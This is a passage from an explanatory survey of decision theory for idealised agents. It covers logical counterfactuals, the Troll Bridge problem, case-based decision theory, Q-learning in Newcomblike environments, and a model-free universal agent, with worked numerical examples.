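Not everyone agrees that this is a mistake. One commenter restated the argument to make it sound sane: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved that I am consistent, so I am inconsistent, and the bridge will collapse. Demski answered with the example of a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves, but reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, that a poor player would bungle the next moves, and that the sacrifice would therefore fail. After some discussion, Demski conceded that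 it can make sense to expect more mistakes after a move that looks foolish. It doesn't make sense if the move looks foolish only because of the mistakes expected to follow it.

The complaint is stronger for an agent that can take risks. Suppose the agent assigns probability 1 to everything PA proves and takes the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. It also has a chicken rule, which makes it take any action to which it assigns probability 0. The troll destroys the bridge if this rule is what makes the agent cross. Suppose that S is provable and the agent crosses. The agent was certain that crossing would get it −10, so only the chicken rule can have made it cross, and the troll destroys the bridge. S again follows from its own provability, so by Löb's theorem PA proves S, and the agent stays.

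This agent refuses to cross even if it would lose only 0.000001 in a collapse. A safe crossing would gain it 10, so even a one-in-a-million chance of one would justify the risk, but the agent never weighs the risk because it is certain of the worst outcome.

Experience doesn't reliably help either. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences and improving them over time. Demski considers an agent that uses it, meets a series of troll bridges, and sometimes crosses at random to learn what happens. In this version, the troll also destroys the bridge on those random crossings. The agent may cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, and then find the Löbian proof and stop. An agent that learns from rewards without reasoning about proofs can do better, because it keeps crossing if its initial estimate of crossing's value is high enough.

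One possible escape is to let proofs influence beliefs less. A logical inductor sets its probabilities from the bets of simulated traders, much as a market sets prices. If the traders can bet only a limited amount, the agent may not believe S even after PA proves it. The agent might then cross because crossing looks good, so S no longer follows from its own provability and the proof never appears. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021) considers this solution unprincipled, because removing the limit would improve the agent's beliefs but lead it to a worse decision.

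*Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes the five-and-ten problem to using a logical "if" in place of a counterfactual one. If the same substitution causes the failure at the bridge, the agent needs a different query.

### Surgery on a graph of computations

Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that uses the functional query on a graph of algorithms as well as physical events. For each action, the agent sets the node for its own algorithm's output to that action, updates everything that depends on that node, and records the expected utility.

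The method works best with copies and partial copies. Soares and Fallenstein describe a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph has an arrow from the agent's algorithm to the opponent's action, and another from a random variable that decides whether the opponent matches or reverses it. With the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the agent gets

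Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

So it cooperates, as it would whenever the opponent matched its action more than 75 per cent of the time. A proof-searching agent has trouble here, because it cannot prove that either action leads to a particular payoff.

Surgery also gets the agent across the bridge if the graph has no arrow from the agent's algorithm to the consistency of PA. Setting the algorithm's output to "cross" then leaves PA consistent, and crossing yields 10. But whoever draws the graph has to decide that this arrow doesn't belong there.

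As with functional decision theory, the main objection is that nobody knows how to draw the graph in general. A copy of the algorithm may be written in a different programming language or deliberately disguised. It also isn't clear which other algorithms change when the agent's does. One that copies the agent 80 per cent of the time obviously changes with it, but Soares and Fallenstein ask what happens to algorithms that only correlate with the agent's, or that belong to other agents with a rough model of how it behaves.

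These questions are hard because surgery on an algorithm is counterpossible, meaning it supposes something logically impossible. Some counterpossibles seem to make good sense. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that we could describe how internet cryptography would fail if P were equal to NP, and that the description would still seem right after someone proved that P and NP are different. Yet in ordinary logic anything follows from a falsehood, so logic alone can't show that one description is better than another. Levinstein and Soares add that functional decision theory needs an account of when two algorithms are similar, although they can treat the classic problems without one. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek names the lack of a theory of counterpossibles as one of functional decision theory's main challenges.

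Some proposals try to avoid the impossibility by replacing the agent instead of its output. *A Possible Resolution to Spurious Counterfactuals* rewrites the five-and-ten problem so that the universe program takes an agent as its input. To evaluate an action, the agent makes a copy of itself that returns that action in this situation, and works out how much the copy would receive. Since the copy doesn't search for proofs, Löb's theorem doesn't apply, and the agent takes the 10.

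A commenter replied that this is in effect the causal "do" operator, so it might fail on the harder problems that proof-based UDT was designed to solve. The post gives such a case. Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a program that reads the agent's code and cooperates only if doing so causes the agent to cooperate. The agent evaluates cooperation by imagining a copy of itself that always cooperates. The opponent would defect against that copy, because the copy would cooperate anyway. The agent therefore expects the opponent to defect whatever the agent does, so it defects too.

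*Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals* goes further and replaces the agent everywhere, including inside predictors. The query becomes what would happen if an agent with a different algorithm were in this situation. The new algorithm does return the action in question, so the query doesn't assume anything impossible.

It is hard to find everything that has to be replaced. A commenter argues that this is the original problem again, because the same program can occur many times in modified but equivalent forms. If the replacement covers all equivalent forms, the commenter says, asking what would happen after it is the same as asking what the action provably implies. The proposal's author would replace only the parts of the world that are equivalent to the agent. The commenter then asks what counts as a part. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules turn cells on a grid on and off, and a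 large enough grid can contain working computers. A definition of "part" that refers only to cells would have to pick out programs running on those computers. The author agrees that this is difficult but points out that functional decision theory has to do the same thing.

### Asking only what follows from present knowledge

Jessica Taylor, another researcher in agent foundations, has described two ways to do without logical counterfactuals. Both start with an example in which a robot learns that its source code is A and then does X. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A returns X. The robot remembers feeling that it could have done Y, but in a world where it did Y, A would have to return Y, and A actually returns X.

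Taylor's "counterfactual nonrealism" holds that there are facts about what the robot does and observes, but none about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Before acting, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can consider what each action implies given what it knows. It then takes the action with the highest guaranteed expected utility. Once it knows its action, the implications about other actions become trivially true and therefore uninformative, but it no longer needs them.

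This avoids impossible worlds and works well if the agent knows the consequences of each action but not yet which one it will take. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent knows that taking the 5 implies getting 5 and taking the 10 implies getting 10, so it takes the 10. The agent doesn't need a graph. If it knows that a copy runs the same code, the link between their actions is another fact it knows.

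Taylor noted the drawback that two agents can give different answers without either being wrong. An observer with more computing power may already know that the robot will do X, so for that observer, the assumption that it does Y implies anything. This makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another chose well.

The query also uses the same kind of implication as proof-based UDT and has the same weaknesses. If the agent becomes certain of its action too early, it can derive spurious counterfactuals. Taylor accepts that the agent probably has to play chicken to prevent this, which makes Troll Bridge a problem.

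Demski separates two ideas. One is that no procedure for working out counterfactuals is objectively correct. The other, which Demski calls the inferential theory, is that an agent should reason about an action exactly as it would about new information. A proof-searching agent does this by adding the action to its axioms, and an evidential agent by conditioning on it. An agent could accept the first idea without the inferential theory, which Demski rejects because of Troll Bridge. If it is established that crossing leads to disaster, then adding "I cross" to what the agent knows makes disaster certain, and this is enough for the Löbian argument to succeed.

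Taylor later wrote a version of nonrealism in linear logic, a system that treats facts as resources and uses them up. In ordinary logic, a premise can be used any number of times. In linear logic, "one dollar yields a candy bar" describes a vending machine, since the dollar is gone afterwards. The five-and-ten problem becomes two rules:

Start → End and $5

Start → End and $10

The agent has only one Start, so it can use only one of the rules. It looks for a proof that gets from Start to End with as many dollars as possible, and the proof it finds is also its plan. No statement in the logic gives what both actions would yield, but the agent is free to construct either proof. Taylor thinks a counterfactual is nothing more than this freedom. Further rules let the agent conclude what its own program returns, but only after it has acted.

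This makes Taylor's query precise, but it doesn't remove the danger of knowing too much too early. If the agent could be assured that its program returns "five", it could prove that taking the 10 yields a million dollars. Taylor acknowledges that the solution is the same as for agents that ask about the best outcomes first. The agent would take the 10, so the assurance would have been false. When a commenter asked what linear logic adds, Taylor replied that the agent doesn't need an infinite proof search, that decisions with several steps are easier to handle, and that the method works even if the agent doesn't know its source code. In that last case, though, the agent can't use its code to infer what its copies will do.

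### Letting the code depend on the policy

Taylor's other proposal keeps counterfactuals but lets the robot's source code vary with its policy. If the robot had a policy of doing Y in this situation, its source code couldn't be A. So it should ask what world it would be in if it had that policy. In that world, its programmers wrote some other program, B, and the robot would have found B when it looked at its code.

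Nothing impossible happens in such a world, because B does return Y. A proof that A returns X does no harm either, because the robot isn't running A in the world where it does Y. Taylor concludes that the agent doesn't need a chicken rule. The query also handles Newcomb's problem, because a predictor who examined a different program would have made a different prediction. Chris Leong likewise argues in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* that making a different decision consistent with the past requires changing the agent's past self, and that in Newcomb's problem this changes the predictor too.

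One drawback is that causation no longer runs only forwards in time, because what the agent sees when it inspects its code depends on its whole policy, including what it would do afterwards. The agent also needs a model of many possible worlds that specifies which programs occur in each. Taylor's model might give a probability distribution over observations for each policy, so the query doesn't need logical counterfactuals but may still use probabilities.

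Demski's main objection is that the nearest world in which the agent has different code may be nothing like the real one. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds of choosing that a left path pays 10 and a right path pays 5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine a world in which its program goes right despite this knowledge. Such a program might be likely only in worlds where going right usually pays 100. The agent would then go right, although this pays 5 in its own world.

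Demski also sketched how such a mistake could recur. Imagine programs that normally go left but make occasional exceptions. The tenth program goes right if at least ten rounds have passed and it has gone right at most a tenth of the time. Suppose one in ten of the worlds containing such programs offers far higher rewards than the real world. Then for some number of rounds near ten, a program that makes exceptions is probably in a very good world. Whenever the real agent has gone left more than about 90 per cent of the time, going right would make it match that program, so it goes right again. It may never learn to go left consistently. Demski admits that the argument is loose and that an actual agent of this kind might reason differently.

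Taylor replied that every approach requires imagining something strange. In a logical counterfactual, we keep the agent's code and suppose that a program that maximises its reward goes right, even though going left would give more reward. It seems less strange to suppose that an agent going right has a different goal, or isn't a maximiser. This is a fair point about which world is more believable, but it doesn't resolve Demski's worry that a believable world may still be useless for deciding what to do in this one.

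Troll Bridge is also unresolved, because the outcome depends on how the agent imagines its alternative code. If the imagined program contains a special instruction to cross, the troll might count that as a dumb reason. Taylor came to prefer nonrealism after working out the linear-logic version, and later said that policy-dependent source code works less well than it first seemed.

### A conditional that proofs don't settle

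Eisenstat's own response to Troll Bridge was to stop deriving counterfactuals from anything else. As Demski develops the idea, the agent's language has a basic conditional, C(A|B), which means "A would happen if B did". The agent has beliefs about such conditionals in the same way that it has beliefs about the weather. The theory places only one firm requirement on them:

C(A|B) and B together imply A.

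If the agent believes it would get 10 by crossing, and it crosses, then it must either get 10 or conclude that the belief was false. This rule lets the agent test a counterfactual by making its condition true. It has no effect on counterfactuals about actions the agent doesn't take.

Demski compares this to probability theory. The axioms of probability rule out combinations of beliefs that don't fit together, but they don't determine how likely rain is. Eisenstat suggested that a theory of counterfactuals could likewise specify which combinations are coherent and leave the rest to the agent. The agent's query is then what it expects to get under C for each action, and it takes the action with the highest expectation, without a chicken rule or forced random trials. It still experiments, but only when it thinks the information would be worth what it might lose, so it doesn't have to press a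 button that would destroy the world to find out what the button does.

This blocks the Troll Bridge argument at the step where the agent considers why it crossed. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10. Earlier agents then had to expect less from crossing, so only a broken logic or the chicken rule could have made them cross. An agent with a basic conditional may still expect 10 from crossing, so it could cross because crossing looked good. The troll would then leave the bridge alone, and the agent would get 10. So S doesn't follow from its own provability, and Löb's theorem can't be used to prove it.

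However, the agent isn't completely free to disregard the proof. If PA proves that crossing yields −10, then by the one rule above, "I would get 10 if I crossed" and "I cross" can't both be true. An agent certain of both would contradict itself, so it can disregard the proof only if it keeps some doubt about whether it will cross. Demski leaves open which further rules would still let it cross.

Demski argues that the theory is too permissive because it lets an agent hold on to beliefs that experience ought to correct. Consider a small version of Newcomb's problem that the agent plays many times, with $1 in the transparent box, $10 or nothing in the opaque one, and a perfect predictor. Let p be the agent's probability that it will take one box. Demski compares two hypotheses about what each choice would bring:

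| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical hypothesis | 10p | 10p + 1 |
| Logical hypothesis | 10 | 1 |

An agent that starts out believing the physical hypothesis can apparently go on believing it and taking both boxes, even though the logical hypothesis correctly predicts the payoff of whichever action the agent takes. One would expect the agent to come to favor the logical hypothesis over time, at least in rounds where it is unsure what it will do. But if it takes one box and gets 10, it then knows that it took one box, so p is 1, and the physical hypothesis implies that taking both would have yielded 11. The agent didn't take both, so no observation can show that this is wrong. Demski has not proved that such an agent always keeps believing the physical hypothesis, but considers the problem a serious fault.

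### Betting against the agent's counterfactuals

Demski gives a more general argument that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones. The argument uses a Dutch book, a series of bets that the agent accepts one at a time even though together they guarantee a loss.

In the small Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent believes the physical hypothesis and gives itself a 50 per cent chance of taking each option. Its counterfactual expectation for taking both boxes is 10 × 0.5 + 1 = 6. Its conditional expectation is 1, because the predictor is perfect. A bookmaker can exploit the difference as follows:

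1. Before the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers a contract that pays 6 minus the amount in the boxes the agent takes, if it takes both, and nothing if it takes one.
2. A bet in advance depends on conditional expectations. The agent has a 50 per cent chance of taking both, and would then expect to receive 6 − 1 = 5, so it values the contract at 2.50. It buys the contract for 2.
3. When the agent chooses, it uses its counterfactual expectations. If it takes both boxes, it expects 6 from them, so the contract would pay 6 − 6 = 0. If it takes one box, the contract pays nothing. The contract now seems worthless either way.
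4. The bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for 1, and the agent accepts.

The agent has lost 1 whichever boxes it takes. The bookmaker needed no information that the agent lacked, and the agent learned nothing between the two trades. The same method works for any action with nonzero probability for which the two expectations differ. If the conditional expectation is higher, the bookmaker reverses the contract. The stakes can also be made small enough that the bet doesn't influence the original choice.

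*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021, *The Philosophical Quarterly*) describes a related case, a single choice in which following causal decision theory loses money on average, and extends it to a Dutch book that takes place over time. Demski's argument is broader because it applies to any theory with its own counterfactuals, including logical ones.

The main weakness is the assumption that the agent is unsure what it will do. An agent that knows it will take both boxes gives probability zero to taking one. It can then believe anything about taking one box without losing a bet, because a bet that depends on that action never pays out. One commenter argued that the source of the uncertainty also matters. Suppose the agent has a small chance of taking each action by accident, and its counterfactuals describe what would happen if it *intended* an action.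 In the unlikely case where the contract pays, the agent took an action it didn't intend, so it has no reason to value the contract by the expectations it used to choose. It may sell the contract back when it is worthless and keep it when it could pay.

Demski grants that the argument doesn't apply to an agent that knows its action, but thinks realistic agents rarely do. Demski says that an agent whose only uncertainty is a small chance of accident may avoid the loss, but causal theory would still advise it to accept the losing trades. That answer will persuade only those who think a decision theory should give good advice to agents that don't fully follow it. The loss from the Dutch book also shrinks as the action becomes less likely, so the argument only weakly constrains beliefs about actions the agent almost never takes.

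### Making the two agree

Troll Bridge is a reason not to compute counterfactuals from conditional probabilities, but the Dutch book argument is a reason to keep the two equal. Demski proposes that they should in fact be equal, without either being defined by the other.

Suppose an agent at the bridge has a counterfactual expectation of 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and its conditional expectations are the same. A bookmaker can't exploit it. If PA proved that crossing yields −10, the conditional expectation for crossing would fall to −10, but the counterfactual expectation could stay at 10. The agent would then cross and get 10, so the Löbian argument fails and PA never proves that crossing yields −10. The conditional expectation therefore stays at 10. The agent can cross because its two expectations for crossing could differ if there were such a proof, even though they never actually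 do.

The troll could respond by destroying the bridge whenever an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Demski thinks this would make the puzzle uninteresting, because agents that decide by conditional expectations refuse to cross and the troll would punish all others. No agent could get the payoff of 10, so refusing to cross would no longer be a mistake.

Nothing yet makes the two numbers agree. Demski suggests adding rules for C that are strong enough to make the expectations converge as the agent learns, but not so strong that a proof about an action settles the counterfactual. Another option is to base decisions on conditional bets, which are refunded if their condition turns out to be false. In the small Newcomb's problem, a bet about taking both boxes would be refunded whenever the agent took only one. The physical hypothesis could then no longer win bets about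 what the other choice would have paid, and the logical hypothesis should gain influence because it is right about the choices the agent makes.

The usual definition of conditional probability won't work for these bets. If PA proves that crossing implies disaster, then the probability of crossing without disaster is zero, and so is its ratio to the probability of crossing. Demski would have to treat conditional probability as basic and allow it to disagree with that ratio even when the agent might cross, which is a bigger departure from standard theory than most philosophers have proposed. The agent would probably need a chicken rule again, but Demski expects that it could still cross because crossing looked good and not because of the rule.

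Both options rely on logical induction, so the agent still has probabilities for its actions, payoffs and counterfactuals. With a basic conditional, the agent still uses a probabilistic world model, but it decides using what it already believes would happen if it crossed, rather than what it would believe on learning that it had crossed. The proposal requires these beliefs to survive experience and betting, but gives little other guidance on where they should come from at first.

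Demski presented this in 2021 as a plan, without having constructed an agent that satisfies it. Part of the plan was to find out when such agents would choose to keep their way of making decisions instead of modifying themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies that question for several versions of UDT. It sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility, whereas earlier work on agents that act on proofs had met serious obstacles from Löb's theorem. The underlying problem is still open. *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct*, a defence of the theory from January 2026, cites Wei Dai's 2023 remark that UDT shows decision theory to be "more puzzling than ever".

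## Valuing actions by how they turned out before

An agent that has faced similar choices can judge what an action would bring about from what it did before and what it got, without needing a proof or a graph. In case-based decision theory, from economics, the agent keeps a record of individual episodes, while in model-free reinforcement learning, from computer science, it condenses them into a running score for each action.

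### Adding up remembered cases

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) published case-based decision theory six years after their paper on maxmin expected utility. A case consists of a decision problem, the action someone took, and the result. The agent's memory is the set of cases it knows about, which may include other people's. When it faces a new problem p, it gives each action a the score

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r)

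The sum runs over the remembered cases in which someone took action a. In each case, q is the old problem, r is the result, u(r) is its utility, and s(p, q) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how similar q is to the current problem p. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

To use the theory, an agent therefore has to answer two questions. It relies on memory for what happened when someone took the action before, and on its own judgement for how similar that earlier problem is to the current one.

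Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, give the example of a couple hiring a nanny. The couple can't list every way in which each candidate might turn out, but they can ask for references, and each reference describes a case. Suppose Ana has two references, Beth has one and Carla has none:

| Remembered case | Similarity | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, first family | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 |
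| Ana, second family | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Beth, only family | 0.5 | 6 | 3.0 |

Ana scores 4.6, Beth 3.0 and Carla 0, so the couple hires Ana. Carla's score is 0 because there are no cases to add up.

The couple needed three similarity judgements and three utilities. To use Savage's theory, they would have to consider 2³ = 8 states if each candidate could turn out only well or badly. Savage's axioms also require preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to those states. That makes 2⁸ = 256 acts, only three of which are available to the couple, one for each candidate they could hire.

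### The aspiration level

Adding the same amount to every utility doesn't affect choices in expected utility theory, but it can here, because some actions have been tried in more cases than others. The zero point is therefore meaningful, and Gilboa and Schmeidler call it the aspiration level, the result that the agent considers just good enough.

Suppose the couple becomes more demanding and subtracts 3 from every utility. Ana's score falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.4 and Beth's to 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so they hire Beth. If they subtract 7 instead, Ana scores −5.2 and Beth −0.5. They then hire Carla, who still scores 0, because the rule ranks an untried action first when everything the agent has tried was disappointing.

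The economist Herbert Simon called this behavior satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. An agent with an empty memory picks an action arbitrarily. If the result is below its aspiration level, the agent tries something else. Once it finds an action that always gives a result above that level, it never tries another.

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent with an aspiration level of 0 that happens to take the 5 first will take the 5 forever. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, it might also settle for $1,000 a round. The agent gets stuck because it never finds out what the other action would have paid, not because a spurious proof misleads it. With an aspiration level between 5 and 10, it would switch to the 10 for good after taking the 5 once.

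So a good aspiration level depends on payoffs that the agent doesn't know yet. *Case-Based Optimization* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1996) lets the level change as the agent repeats the same problem. A "realistic" rule moves the level towards the best average payoff found so far, and an "ambitious" rule also starts it high or raises it from time to time. The probability that the agent eventually chooses only actions with the highest expected utility can be made as close to 1 as desired by starting the level high enough. If the agent keeps raising the level, that probability is exactly 1.

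Oddly, a sum can also favor an action just because it was tried more often. An action that paid 1 on each of ten identical occasions scores 10, while an action that paid 4 on each of two such occasions scores only 8. Gilboa and Schmeidler also consider a similarity-weighted average, under which Beth would have beaten Ana from the start, by 6 to about 3.3. But when an action has only one case, the average gives that case full weight, even if it has almost nothing in common with the present problem. They prefer the sum, partly because it leads to the best action when the aspiration level adjusts, while the average doesn't.

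### What the axioms establish

A score of zero is implausible for many untried actions. For example, a shopper who has never bought a product may know others by the same maker. *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1997) therefore measures similarity between problem-action pairs. Driving on the left in New York can then be more like driving on the right in London than like driving on the left in London.

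They also give axioms for this version. Keep the agent's past problems and actions fixed, and imagine different lists of results that those actions might have had. For each list, the agent has a ranking of the actions now available. The axioms are:

- Order and continuity: these are Milnor's conditions, applied to lists of results instead of tables.
- Additivity: if two lists both favour action a over action b, so does the list made by adding their results together.
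- Neutrality: if every past result was exactly at the aspiration level, the agent is indifferent between all actions.
- Diversity: for any four actions, and any order of them, some list of results would make the agent rank them strictly in that order.

An agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it ranks actions by a similarity-weighted sum whose weights meet a technical condition. With at least four actions, the agent's choices determine how much more one action resembles a past case than another does, apart from the unit of measurement. An observer can therefore infer these differences in similarity from the agent's preferences, just as an observer can infer an agent's probabilities in Savage's theory. The 1997 theorem takes the utilities as given, but *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory* (Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker, 2002) derives them from preferences as well.

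An agent can satisfy the axioms and still judge similarity badly. A couple who judged earlier families similar to them only by the colour of their front doors could satisfy all of the axioms. Gilboa and Schmeidler don't claim that rationality requires additivity, the axiom their derivation relies on most. The theory also has some support as a description of how people behave. *Predicting human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma using case-based decision theory* (Guilfoos and Pape, 2016) found that it could explain how overall cooperation changed over time in an earlier experiment with repeated games.

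### Q-learning

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from rewards. A model-free agent learns how good its actions are without learning to predict what its environment will do next. The best-known model-free method is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in the 1980s. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. Each number estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes a in s and then acts as well as it can, with later rewards counting for less.

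When the agent takes action a in state s, gets reward r and arrives in state s′, it updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, b))

The maximum is over the actions b available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. For example, suppose the old entry is 4, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, the reward is 2, and the best entry for the new state is 10. The latest experience gives an estimate of 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, so the new entry is halfway between 4 and 11, at 7.5.

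The agent makes this update after it arrives in s′, so it never has to predict s′. With 100 states and 4 actions, its table has 400 entries, one for each state-action pair. A model that stored the probability of each next state would need 100 numbers for each pair, or 40,000 in total.

However, the table is unreliable for actions that the agent doesn't take. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that an agent can learn the value of its own behaviour correctly and still not learn what other actions would have yielded. So the agent has to explore. An "ε-greedy" agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but takes another with a small probability ε. A "softmax" agent is more likely to take an action the higher its entry is, and a setting called the temperature determines how random its choices are.

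An agent that explores answers its question about what an action yields by taking that action, which may cause a large loss or be impossible to undo. Exploring means the agent never has to reason about what its own source code will do. But an experiment may not show what the action would yield as a habit. For example, Demski and Garrabrant describe a job applicant whose rare thefts go unpunished.

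### When the environment predicts the learner

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments in which rewards can depend on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses, as well as on its action. One example is a self-driving car that drives carefully on some randomly chosen days and aggressively on the others. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, and careful driving gets better results. But once careful cars are common, people learn to cut them off, so the trips take longer and some of the safety benefit disappears.

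Their version of Newcomb's problem has $5 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor knows the probability p that the agent will take one box, and fills the opaque box with that same probability. The expected rewards are:

One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

The policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5p + 5

Taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one, whatever p is, but the policy's payoff is highest when p is 1. A Q-learner stores an estimate of each action's value but not of the policy's payoff.

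Suppose the agent nearly always takes one box and gets about 10. When it occasionally tries both, the opaque box is usually full, so it gets about 15. It starts taking both more often, the predictor starts leaving the opaque box empty, and the agent ends up with about 5. By then, trying one box yields almost nothing, so the agent doesn't go back to it. The job applicant would learn to steal in the same way.

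Bell and colleagues describe where such learners can end up with a concept from philosophical decision theory. A policy is ratifiable if every action it sometimes takes has the highest expected reward of any action, given that the agent follows that policy. They proved that if a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy, provided that two conditions hold:

1. The learner's choices become greedy, so the probability that it takes an action with the highest estimated value approaches 1.
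2. Its estimates become accurate whenever its policy converges.

A Q-learner with a table meets the second condition if it tries every action infinitely often, uses suitable learning rates, and faces an environment that responds continuously to its policy. Every such environment has at least one ratifiable policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, so a learner that keeps exploring can't settle on taking just one box.

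An agent that stops exploring faces a weaker restriction. The actions it still takes must be equally good, but the ones it has given up may be better. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this restriction, including one-boxing, so the agent can keep collecting 10 a round as long as it doesn't learn what it would get by occasionally taking both boxes.

The result also depends on what the predictor knows. If it foresees each actual choice, including those made as experiments, then taking one box always yields 10 and taking both always yields 5, so a Q-learner learns to take one. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports experiments in which ordinary reinforcement learners facing Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma learned the action with the highest expected utility. Bell and colleagues think a predictor that knows only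 the probabilities is more realistic for AI systems, since someone with the source code could work out each action's probability without foreseeing the random draw.

Some learners never settle at all. In Death in Damascus, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in the 1970s, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted where he will go and waits for him there. Bell and colleagues give survival a reward of 10 and death 0. If the agent stays in Damascus with probability p, Death waits there with the same probability:

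Damascus: 10 × (1 − p)

Aleppo: 10 × p

These are equal only when p is 0.5, so tossing a coin is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the best policy, with an average reward of 5.

An ε-greedy agent can't choose a city by tossing a fair coin, because it always has a favourite. With ε at 0.1 and Damascus as the favourite, staying yields 1 on average and fleeing yields 9. The estimate for Aleppo therefore eventually overtakes the one for Damascus, Aleppo becomes the favourite, and Death follows. The agent keeps switching and averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, and a smaller ε lowers this average further.

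A softmax agent can choose both cities equally often. In simulations of a version with unequal payoffs, it reliably learned the best policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose all three equally often. A learner close to that policy tends to move away from it, and they proved that a softmax agent with a falling temperature almost surely never converges to it. They suspect, but haven't proved, that the same is true of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the agent's probabilities, if a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds. In simulations of that game, ε-greedy agents switched from one favourite action to another in longer and longer cycles.

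One solution is to learn the values of whole policies. A learner that compared policies by their value, 5p + 5, would choose p = 1 and take one box. Bell and colleagues note that earlier studies of such learners usually found that they converge to the best of the policies they consider. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* also takes Bell and colleagues' results as a reason to evaluate policies directly. The drawback is that there are many more values to learn. With two actions and ten observations, a Q-table has 20 entries, but there are 1,024 deterministic policies, and Death in Damascus requires randomised ones too. The agent would also have to follow each policy long enough for the predictor to respond to it.

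An environment can be even harder if it can simulate the agent and react to what the agent would do in hypothetical situations. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) consider such environments in *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that an agent has to reflect on itself to do well across many of them, so its average performance can be used to measure self-reflection.

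### A universal agent without a model

A Q-table works only if the agent can tell which state it is in. In general reinforcement learning, the next observation and reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The standard ideal agent for this setting is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which assigns a prior probability to every environment in a large class and plans the best policy for the resulting mixture. Until recently, researchers had proved optimality in this setting only for agents that used an explicit model of their environment.

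Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, introduced the first that doesn't, which they call AIQI. It works as follows:

1. For each action, the agent predicts its return, a discounted sum of the rewards over the next H steps, from its whole history and that action. It rounds returns down to one of M levels.
2. To make these predictions, it uses a weighted mixture of many possible return-predictors, and it gives more weight to those that have predicted well.
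3. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that with a small probability τ it picks an action at random.

The agent can't check its prediction of a return over H steps until those H steps have passed. Kim and Lee therefore use several predictors in rotation. Each one learns from returns N steps apart, where N is at least H, so the earlier returns are complete by the time it predicts again.

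Their main theorem concerns ε-optimality, where ε is now the shortfall the designer will accept. If H, M and N are large enough, τ is small enough, and the predictors have a "grain of truth", then with probability 1 the agent's expected return eventually stays within ε of the best possible from its current position. For example, if γ is 0.9, returns lie between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.1, the conditions require H to be at least 66, N at least 104, M at least 1,000, and τ at most 0.001.

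The demanding assumption is the grain of truth, which requires each mixture to include a predictor that is exactly right about the returns the agent will get. But those returns depend on what the agent does later, which depends on its predictions. AIXI avoids this circularity because it plans its future actions and so doesn't have to predict them. Kim and Lee's agent needs no model of its environment, but it must predict its returns, which involves predicting its own later actions.

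One way to satisfy the assumption is to use a reflective oracle, which answers questions, sometimes at random, about programs that may consult the same oracle. No ordinary program can do this, so the theorem describes an ideal. Kim and Lee also experimented with an approximation that a computer can run.

The guarantee also doesn't protect against irreversible mistakes, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. If a random experiment destroys everything of value, the agent counts as optimal from then on, since no policy could do better. The theorem assumes that the environment responds only to the history and the current action. This excludes a predictor that reads the agent's probabilities directly, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the results on Newcomb's problem.

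The lack of a model also matters when the agent learns by watching another agent. AIXI can learn to act optimally from another agent's experience whenever any agent could. AIQI can't always, because it learns how well each action turned out when the other agent chose what came next. If the other agent always followed a good opening move with a blunder, AIQI would learn that the opening was bad. A model of the environment would let it work out what would happen if a better move followed.

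Kim and Lee conclude that an agent can be asymptotically optimal without an explicit world model. Their result leaves open whether a policy that performs this well must implicitly contain a model.

### Where similarity comes from

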